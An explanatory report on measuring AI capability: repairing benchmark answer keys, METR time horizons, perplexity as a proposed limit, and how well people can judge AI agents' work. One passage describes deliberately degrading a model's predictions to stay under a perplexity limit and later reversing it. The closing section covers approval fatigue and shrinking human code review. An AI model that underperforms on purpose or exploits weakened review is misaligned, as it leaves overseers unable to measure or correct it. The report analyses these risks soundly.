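One approach is to have several experts judge each question separately. Zhai and colleagues had two teams independently propose repairs to each faulty question, and a third group of experts choose between the proposals or combine them. They marked a question as uncertain if the experts could not resolve it, which is better than forcing an answer. They also had several AI models attempt every question eight times, and looked closely at the questions where the models' answers strongly disagreed with the key.

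Experts can also solve the question from scratch. Ansari and colleagues had to do this for CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems whose official answers are private. Their reviewers solved 56 of the problems and used their answers as a new key. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6 per cent against this key before anyone reworded a question, compared with its published score of 32.3 per cent on all 70 problems. The difference probably comes more from errors in the official marking than from faults in the questions.

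Some questions have more than one right answer because they leave out a convention. One CritPt problem asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common units of spin to use, and the two answers differed by a factor of four. Reviewers added the missing formula. Chandra and colleagues found two such questions after their final runs and changed their answer key to accept the conventions that the agents had used.

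AI systems increasingly do the first round of checking. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed them thoroughly before Epoch AI released the corrected version. OpenAI used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Its agents, supervised by a researcher, judged 200 of them broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers' higher count is some reassurance that the agents were not reporting faults that did not exist, but neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed.

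### When the key comes from the kind of system being tested

A key that AI systems have helped to correct may share their mistakes. If a similar model decides all 69 cases where the system and the key disagree on the earlier benchmark of 1,000 questions, it might correct all 50 errors in the key but also accept 15 of the system's 20 wrong answers, because it learned from much the same data as the system. The system would then score 99.5 per cent on the corrected key, although its true success rate is 98 per cent.

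Reviewing only the questions where the system and the original key disagree adds another bias, because nobody rechecks a question where both give the same wrong answer. Shared mistakes are rare when the answer is a long number and the expert worked alone. They are more likely if the expert used AI to find the answer, as some of Chandra and colleagues' contributors did.

Human reviewers do not remove the circularity if they see an AI's opinion first. For Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues' reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review alongside the question, the answer key and the model's answer. But their reviewers for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt had to outline their own approach before reading any reference solution, though they could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves. OpenAI's engineers judged each SWE-Bench Pro task before they looked at the automated analysis.

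Besides changing good keys, AI reviewers can leave bad ones in place. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. When the researchers supplied a false solution, the models deferred to it and marked less accurately. A model checking a key should therefore solve the question before it sees the key.

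A correction prompted by an AI system need not be circular if people can check it themselves. For example, anyone can confirm that a ratio of two positive numbers is not −√2. The corrections to TheoPhysEval are also fairly convincing, because the experts found the errors in their own work and had no obvious reason to concede them falsely. The risk of circularity is greater when a model's long argument persuades a reviewer who cannot check it independently.

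Evaluators can estimate how many errors remain in an answer key by having experts, without AI help, answer a random sample of questions, including those where the system and the key agree. If the experts find no errors in 100 questions, the upper bound on the key's error rate is still about 3 per cent. That bound is too high to certify a system that fails 1 per cent of the time, and the experts will make some mistakes too.

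## General measures when tasks become too long to time on people

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators replace it with a harder one, and nobody can directly compare scores on the two. METR tried to avoid this by measuring tasks in a familiar unit, the time they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The measure depends on having people do the tasks, but leading systems now succeed at tasks so long that METR has timed few people on them.

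### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 software and research tasks that a program can score. In one of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, the system picks out the shell script from four file names. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The procedure has four steps:

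1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so times of one hour and four hours average two hours.
2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the system's time horizon.

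The curve is a logistic function, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Suppose a system succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks that take people 30 minutes and 20 per cent of those that take eight hours. The curve through these two points has h = 2 hours and β = 1, which gives 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 at 30 minutes and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 at eight hours. The system's time horizon is therefore two hours, although it never attempted a two-hour task. Its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes, and its 95 per cent horizon is about six minutes.

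A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though the system may finish them in five minutes. This horizon doesn't mean that the system can do half of everything people do in two hours, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and machine learning.

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and about 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Over that period, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. The 80 per cent horizons grew at nearly the same rate but were four to six times shorter.

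The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. If METR happens to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon rises together and the trend hardly changes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, probably because averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

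### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50 per cent, evaluators need tasks it usually fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The extra tasks narrowed the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50 per cent task length, but the interval still ran from 170 to 729 minutes, with a central estimate of 320.

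The new tasks also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. METR says this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different range of difficulty, and that the update showed how important it is to define the task distribution.

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite that should take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

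The interval is so wide because small differences in success at the top of the range correspond to large differences in the horizon. Suppose a system passes 14 of 20 tasks that take people 16 hours. With a sample that small, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 90 per cent. If β is 1, the horizon is 16 hours at a success rate of 50 per cent, 37 hours at 70 per cent and 144 hours at 90 per cent.

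Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that such a suite has run out of hard tasks only for people satisfied with 50 per cent success. The same tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80 or 95 per cent, and he considers reliability the main weakness of current systems. This is a good reason to report the 80 per cent horizon. A 95 per cent horizon is harder to measure, and Kwa and colleagues did not think their data allowed a confident estimate. Broken tasks, like errors in an answer key, also matter more at that level.

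### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, gives new estimates based on longer and more open-ended tasks. It puts the doubling time of models' time horizons at about 3.6 months and the horizons of leading models at about a working week. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimated that the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

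At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so if systems can do 40-hour tasks now, systems next autumn would be able to do 400-hour tasks. Timing three people on each of two such tasks would take 2,400 hours, almost as long as all of the more than 800 human attempts in Kwa and colleagues' study, which took 2,529 hours. Evaluators will therefore rely increasingly on estimates of how long people would take, and any error in those estimates will directly affect the measured horizon.

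The update also included work that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The staff are well qualified to judge because they design evaluations themselves, but the result would be less striking if they were strict enough to reject most proposals from people too. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

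Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the uneven results to training. Developers can automatically reward a model for code that passes its tests or an answer that matches the key, but not for choosing a promising research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them. If this explanation is right, models' time horizon on tasks that a program can score may grow quickly without a similar improvement in judgement.

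METR has also tried measuring AI capability in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two leading contributors and an AI model estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

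This measure suits long projects because no one has to finish the same task as the agent. But it needs a goal that a program can measure, such as training time, and a record of what people spent to reach it. METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

### Success on OpenAI's own research work

AI companies can also count how often agents succeed at the work that employees actually give them. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported these estimated success rates for its coding agents:

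| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives rates of 72 per cent for answering technical questions and 29 per cent for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for work on research infrastructure.

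These tasks are a better sample of real research than any benchmark, but the mix of tasks can change over time. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks throughout the year. If monitoring rises from a fifth of the tasks to half, with coding making up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 52 per cent even though the agents have not improved. If researchers instead give better agents harder problems, the success rate can understate the improvement.

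### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI systems can do at work. He estimates the horizon at 80 per cent success to be about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools.

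Naam compares these figures with an extrapolation of METR's results. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among the models METR has tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the index. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies, so the gap is widening.

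Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix problems in METR's code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Maintainers already know the code, whereas the people METR timed on its benchmark had relevant skills but did not know the particular project. If OpenAI's time estimates describe researchers who know their own systems, a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the 33-fold gap to somewhere between twofold and sevenfold.

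Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold and says it is too small to explain the whole gap. The rest plausibly comes from the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback, although the growth trend was similar for messy and tidy tasks. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of people so small and biased, that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers.

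The choice of success level might explain why the gap widens, which a constant difference between contractors and researchers cannot. We can roughly fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two rows of figures, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range. The 50 per cent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Success improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 80 per cent at a task length much shorter than its 50 per cent horizon. The 80 per cent figures are weak evidence because they are extrapolations far below two hours, although the one for October agrees with Naam's estimate.

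The 80 per cent horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks. If one task in ten is impossible, a system must succeed on 89 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. In the earlier invented example, this would cut the 80 per cent horizon from 30 minutes to 15. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it depends on an estimate of how many tasks were impossible.

Naam's data are good evidence that a 40-hour horizon does not mean an agent can do a researcher's week of work. They are weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because he compares OpenAI's results with an extrapolation through a second index and with forecasts that METR did not make. In other cases, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, agents have done better than a naive reading of their measured horizons would suggest, writing a browser and a C compiler that would take people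 weeks or months. Those projects are unusually well specified. The same agents can therefore have a horizon of weeks on one task distribution and of minutes on another.

### Whether a score has a unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a true unit. On this view, even if horizons were measured perfectly, nobody could say whether a system with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon.

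The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as the step from 30 to 40. Lewis calls a scale with equal steps like this an interval scale. Exam marks do not form an interval scale of ability. If Alice scores 3 out of 10 in mathematics, Bob 4 and Carol 6, Carol is probably the best of the three, but it would be wrong to conclude that she is 50 per cent better than Bob, or that her lead over him is twice his lead over Alice. The marks count correct answers exactly, but one extra mark may reflect a large difference in mathematical ability at some points on the scale and almost none at others.

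How fast AI capability appears to grow, as measured by time horizon, depends on the choice of scale. METR's estimate rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Opus 4.6. If each extra hour is an equal gain in capability, that release was a bigger advance than all earlier progress in computing, which Lewis gives as a reason to doubt the hourly scale. If we plot the logarithm of the horizon instead, each doubling counts as an equal step and the steepening curve becomes a straight line. Both graphs rank the models identically, and we can't tell from the data which shape is right.

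There is also evidence that equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing graphs of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

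Epoch AI's index has a similar problem. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α = 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent as two. Those sizes depend on the assumed curve. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the data equally well, but grants that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same.

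His larger worry is that people design benchmarks to separate current models. If progress slowed, benchmark makers might respond with tests that spread models out over a narrower range of ability. If the assumed curve did not fit those tests, the index could keep rising at its old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four general measures, including the index and the logarithm of METR's horizon, have sped up relative to a single trend from 2023. Lewis thinks that shared flaws in measurement could explain why two of these measures agree, in which case their agreement adds little evidence of a speedup.

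For games, the odds of winning provide a better unit of ability. In the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings, doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of winning against any opponent. This works because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it. In programming, a model that beats another on 99.9 per cent of problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it is not 1,000 times better.

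Lewis's argument undermines claims about how fast general capability is growing, and claims that one model was a "big leap". It does not undermine rankings, so a contract can still require a new system to do at least as well as a named older one on stated tasks. The horizon also remains meaningful as a number of hours. Someone who wants to know whether an agent can handle a particular two-hour job needs its success rate on such jobs, not a unit of capability.

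### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another general measure in late November. *Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts text. Such a model reads a text in pieces called *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and at each point gives a probability to every possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the formula is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)
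perplexity = e^L

The term p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. L, the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, is the *cross-entropy loss*. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/2. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing at random among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

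Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, so it needs no grader and no timing of people. The calculation takes moments, and the score can keep improving as long as the model's predictions can. Evaluators need text that the model has not seen in training, because a memorised page would have a perplexity close to 1.

On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested measuring this by perplexity. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond a limit. The limits would change over time.

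In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi considers perplexity a useful step but notes that companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. For example, a text with an overall probability of 1/256 has a perplexity of 4 if a model divides it into four tokens, but 16 if it divides it into two. Calculating perplexity per character instead would remove this difference. Companies would still have to agree on the test text, since a model that predicts scientific papers better than another may be worse at predicting casual conversation. Outsiders could check the figures only with access to the models' probabilities, which companies often keep private.

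Pachocki's proposal concerns the *base model*, which has completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text. Developers then train it further, often by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning). By OpenAI's own figures, perplexity barely improved between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, by Lee's figures. Part of the lack of improvement in perplexity may be an artefact, since OpenAI changed its tokens in between and used little test text, but only a very large error could hide a ninetyfold increase.

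Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection follows from the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because a company at its perplexity limit could keep improving its models in the later stage of training.

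Gaming is a particular danger when a measure is used to set a limit, because a company near the limit benefits from making its model look worse. It could halve the probability that its model gives to each likely token and spread the remainder over unlikely ones. This would roughly double the perplexity, and the company could reverse the change whenever it wanted to use the model.

Predicting text well takes broad ability. A model has to do a calculation to predict its last line, and knowing medicine helps it predict a doctor's diagnosis. Perplexity averages such cases with many easy ones, such as completing a common phrase, so a large gain in medicine might hardly change the average. It also does not test whether a system can plan, use tools or recover from a mistake over a week of work. Perplexity is a precise measure of one capability, but the evidence that it tracks the others is weak.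 If OpenAI had adopted a limit in 2023 that allowed only slightly better prediction than GPT-4's, GPT-5.2 might well have stayed within it.

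## How well people can judge the work of AI agents

Somebody usually has to judge the work that an agent does for an employer, whereas a model's perplexity can be calculated without human judgement. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that ran AI agents and surveyed people working on 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. They found that 74 per cent of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation, and that 75 per cent of the teams did not use formal benchmarks. These organisations' knowledge of their agents' abilities is therefore only as reliable as the judgement of the people who check the work.

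People can no longer check a kind of work if, with the time and tools they actually have, they are nearly as likely to approve bad work as good work. A reviewer who could find a fault in a day, for example, may have only ten minutes.

### Three ways for checking to fail

Checking can cost more than it is worth. Suppose a reviewer takes an hour, worth $100, to check a software change, and catches half of the faulty ones. A fault that gets through costs $2,000 to fix later. If a share f of the changes are faulty, a review saves f × 0.5 × $2,000 on average, which is more than $100 only if f is above 10 per cent. Once the agent gets more than 90 per cent of its changes right, a company that counts only these costs will stop reviewing them, and will no longer find out whether the agent is still that accurate.

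Experts may also be unable to tell good work from bad, however much time they are paid to spend on it. Their scores then hardly depend on which system did the work.

Experts may disagree about what counts as good work. Two editors can find the same strengths and weaknesses in a report and still give opposite verdicts because one wants a short report and the other a thorough one. An evaluator cannot calculate how often either editor is right without first choosing a standard.

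These problems need different remedies, and they appear at different times in different fields. In software, the effort of checking has become a problem, though good engineers can still judge most single changes. In mathematics, AI systems have produced proofs that nobody can read, but a proof checker can confirm them. Computer security has a similar advantage. Building a program that exploits a flaw is hard, but testing whether it works is usually easy and gives a clear result, as Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rising From the Ashes*. Experts disagreed about which research proposals were best long before AI systems wrote any.

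### How a weaker judge affects a measurement

Evaluators often show a judge two answers to the same task and ask which is better. Suppose that system A gives a better answer than system B on a share w of tasks, and that the judge picks the better answer with probability c. The judge will prefer A on a share

wc + (1 − w)(1 − c) = ½ + (2c − 1)(w − ½)

of the tasks. A perfect judge would measure A's full lead over one half, which is w − ½, but a fallible one shrinks it by a factor of 2c − 1. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed grows as 1/(2c − 1)².

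The table covers the case where A really is better on 60 per cent of tasks. The last column gives the number of comparisons at which A's measured lead equals the 95 per cent margin of error.

| Judge's accuracy | Share of comparisons A wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% | about 100 |
| 77% | 55.4% | about 330 |
| 60% | 52.0% | about 2,400 |
| 53% | 50.6% | about 27,000 |

If accuracy falls from 77 to 60 per cent, the evaluation needs about seven times as many comparisons ((0.54/0.20)² ≈ 7). At 20 minutes of expert time per comparison, it would take 800 hours instead of 110. At 50 per cent accuracy, no number of comparisons is enough.

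The formula also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent of which system wrote the answer. If the judges tend to prefer longer answers and B writes longer ones, more comparisons will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by counting *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

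The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues estimate, more conservatively, that AI raised each developer's output by about half, and the rest of the increase may have had other causes.

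The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. As the typical one was also longer, each reviewer faced very roughly 3.5 times as many lines. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
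| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

As the total number of pull requests tripled, the number with written human comments rose by about two thirds, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. Those changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than the same developer's other changes in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging.

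The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is fairly good evidence. If AI had been breaking the product every day while reviewers approved the changes with little scrutiny, the company would probably have undone far more of them.

The stable rate of reversals shows little about less obvious faults. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing it is better than repairing it. They have no reason to undo code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. They may also have repaired some faulty changes instead of undoing them, because an agent can write a repair quickly. At the usage levels of April 2026, bug fixes per developer had risen to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.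 He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but this comparison misses faults that a colleague fixed or that came to light later.

This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar trend in leading open-source AI projects. Code output rose while human review comments per line fell, and the rate was far lower for automated accounts. Better code could explain some of the decline, since it needs fewer comments, but the growing volume of AI-written code is also stretching human reviewers. People inside the AI companies may read code even less. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI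 researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore".

### Code written and code used

A company that cannot review all its new code might instead look at what the code achieves. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) analysed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that AI raised the number of *commits* (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line as the developer types, 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 per cent with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not rise.

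Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. A standard formula from economics shows what 0.25 implies. If AI and human effort matter equally at first, output is

Y = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8, a 180 per cent increase, and H stays the same, then Y rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort cannot raise Y above 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption made for this illustration, but the result is close to the 30 per cent rise in releases.

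Reviewing is only one possible bottleneck. Someone also has to decide what to build, and users may not want another app. An agent's contribution could therefore look like 180 per cent, 30 per cent or nothing, depending on whether we count commits, releases or usage. Commits are the easiest to count, but they are the weakest evidence of the work's quality.

### How experts judged research proposals

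An engineer can run a program to see whether it works, but a research proposal offers nothing to run. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models can predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. To do this they first had to find out how far the researchers agreed with one another:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions.
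2. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety took part. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their own confidence.
3. The four split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

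They then checked these 92 preferences against the scores of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. Agreement was 83 per cent for pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs met that condition.

The 77 per cent figure describes the clearest cases. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on 53 per cent of all comparisons, hardly better than tossing a coin. Discussion alone did not help, and agreement across all comparisons was 49 per cent afterwards. It reached 68 per cent only where a researcher was still strongly confident after the discussion, which was the case in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Requiring a two-point gap in scores raised it further.

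Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9 per cent one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. More time and clearer writing might settle these. Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new conditions, which an experiment could settle. But 21 per cent arose because the researchers gave different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility. No experiment can show which weights are right. (The remaining cases were mostly miscellaneous.)

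Baig and colleagues refer to the 77 per cent as the experts' accuracy, but it measures agreement. If two judges each pick the better proposal with probability c and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)²

If two equally accurate experts choose between two answers and make independent mistakes, agreement of 77 per cent would mean that each is right about 87 per cent of the time, and agreement of 53 per cent that each is right about 62 per cent. Experts who agree only slightly more often than chance may therefore still know something. But if they share mistakes, for example because they trained in the same programmes, they can agree often and both be wrong.

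By the same reasoning, if the experts' labels are right 87 per cent of the time, a model with perfect judgement would score only 87 per cent, and one that shared the experts' mistakes could score higher.

### How the models did

The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 per cent of the time, and the lowest-scoring agreed about 41 per cent of the time. With 92 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents.

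A model may score low on this test because it applies a different standard, not because it lacks judgement. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall average was 60 per cent, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. A model choosing at random would be expected to get half of them. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although both researchers and models had been told not to focus on that. Removing the question improved the models' scores on these pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

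The experts also judged the proposals quickly. They had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter on the online post about *TASTE* calculated. Anyone who judges a four-month project in ten minutes will probably make many mistakes. The results therefore show how well experts agree at that speed, and they might agree more if they spent a day on each proposal.

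### Blind comparisons with human work

All of the proposals in TASTE came from a model. Other studies have reviewers compare AI work with human work without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's GDPval, for example, people from the relevant occupation compare a model's finished work on a professional task with a human professional's. Blinding removes prejudice about the author, but it does not help reviewers notice errors such as a wrong figure deep in a long report.

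*IdeaTaste* (2026) applies the method to research ideas. Six language models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

Reviewers often use clear writing as a quick sign of clear thinking. That sign is misleading if AI systems write almost as well as people but choose less promising approaches. However, the gap in expected success may be partly an artefact. Researchers rarely publish projects that fail, so the published papers, unlike the proposals, had already been selected for success.

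AI models look much better when experiments decide the result. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, gives a model or a person a fixed research problem and measures how well they design experiments and learn from the results. The score depends on how much computing they need to reach a given result. The study recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about one thirtieth of the cost.

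*TasteVal* and TASTE measure different abilities, because choosing a good experiment for a given problem differs from choosing a good problem. Both results can therefore be right. But an evaluator who had only expert opinions about the models' judgement would have missed the strength that the experiments showed.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, people approve without paying close attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Over time they also lose practice at the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because an operator who rarely has to intervene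 is badly prepared for an emergency that requires it.

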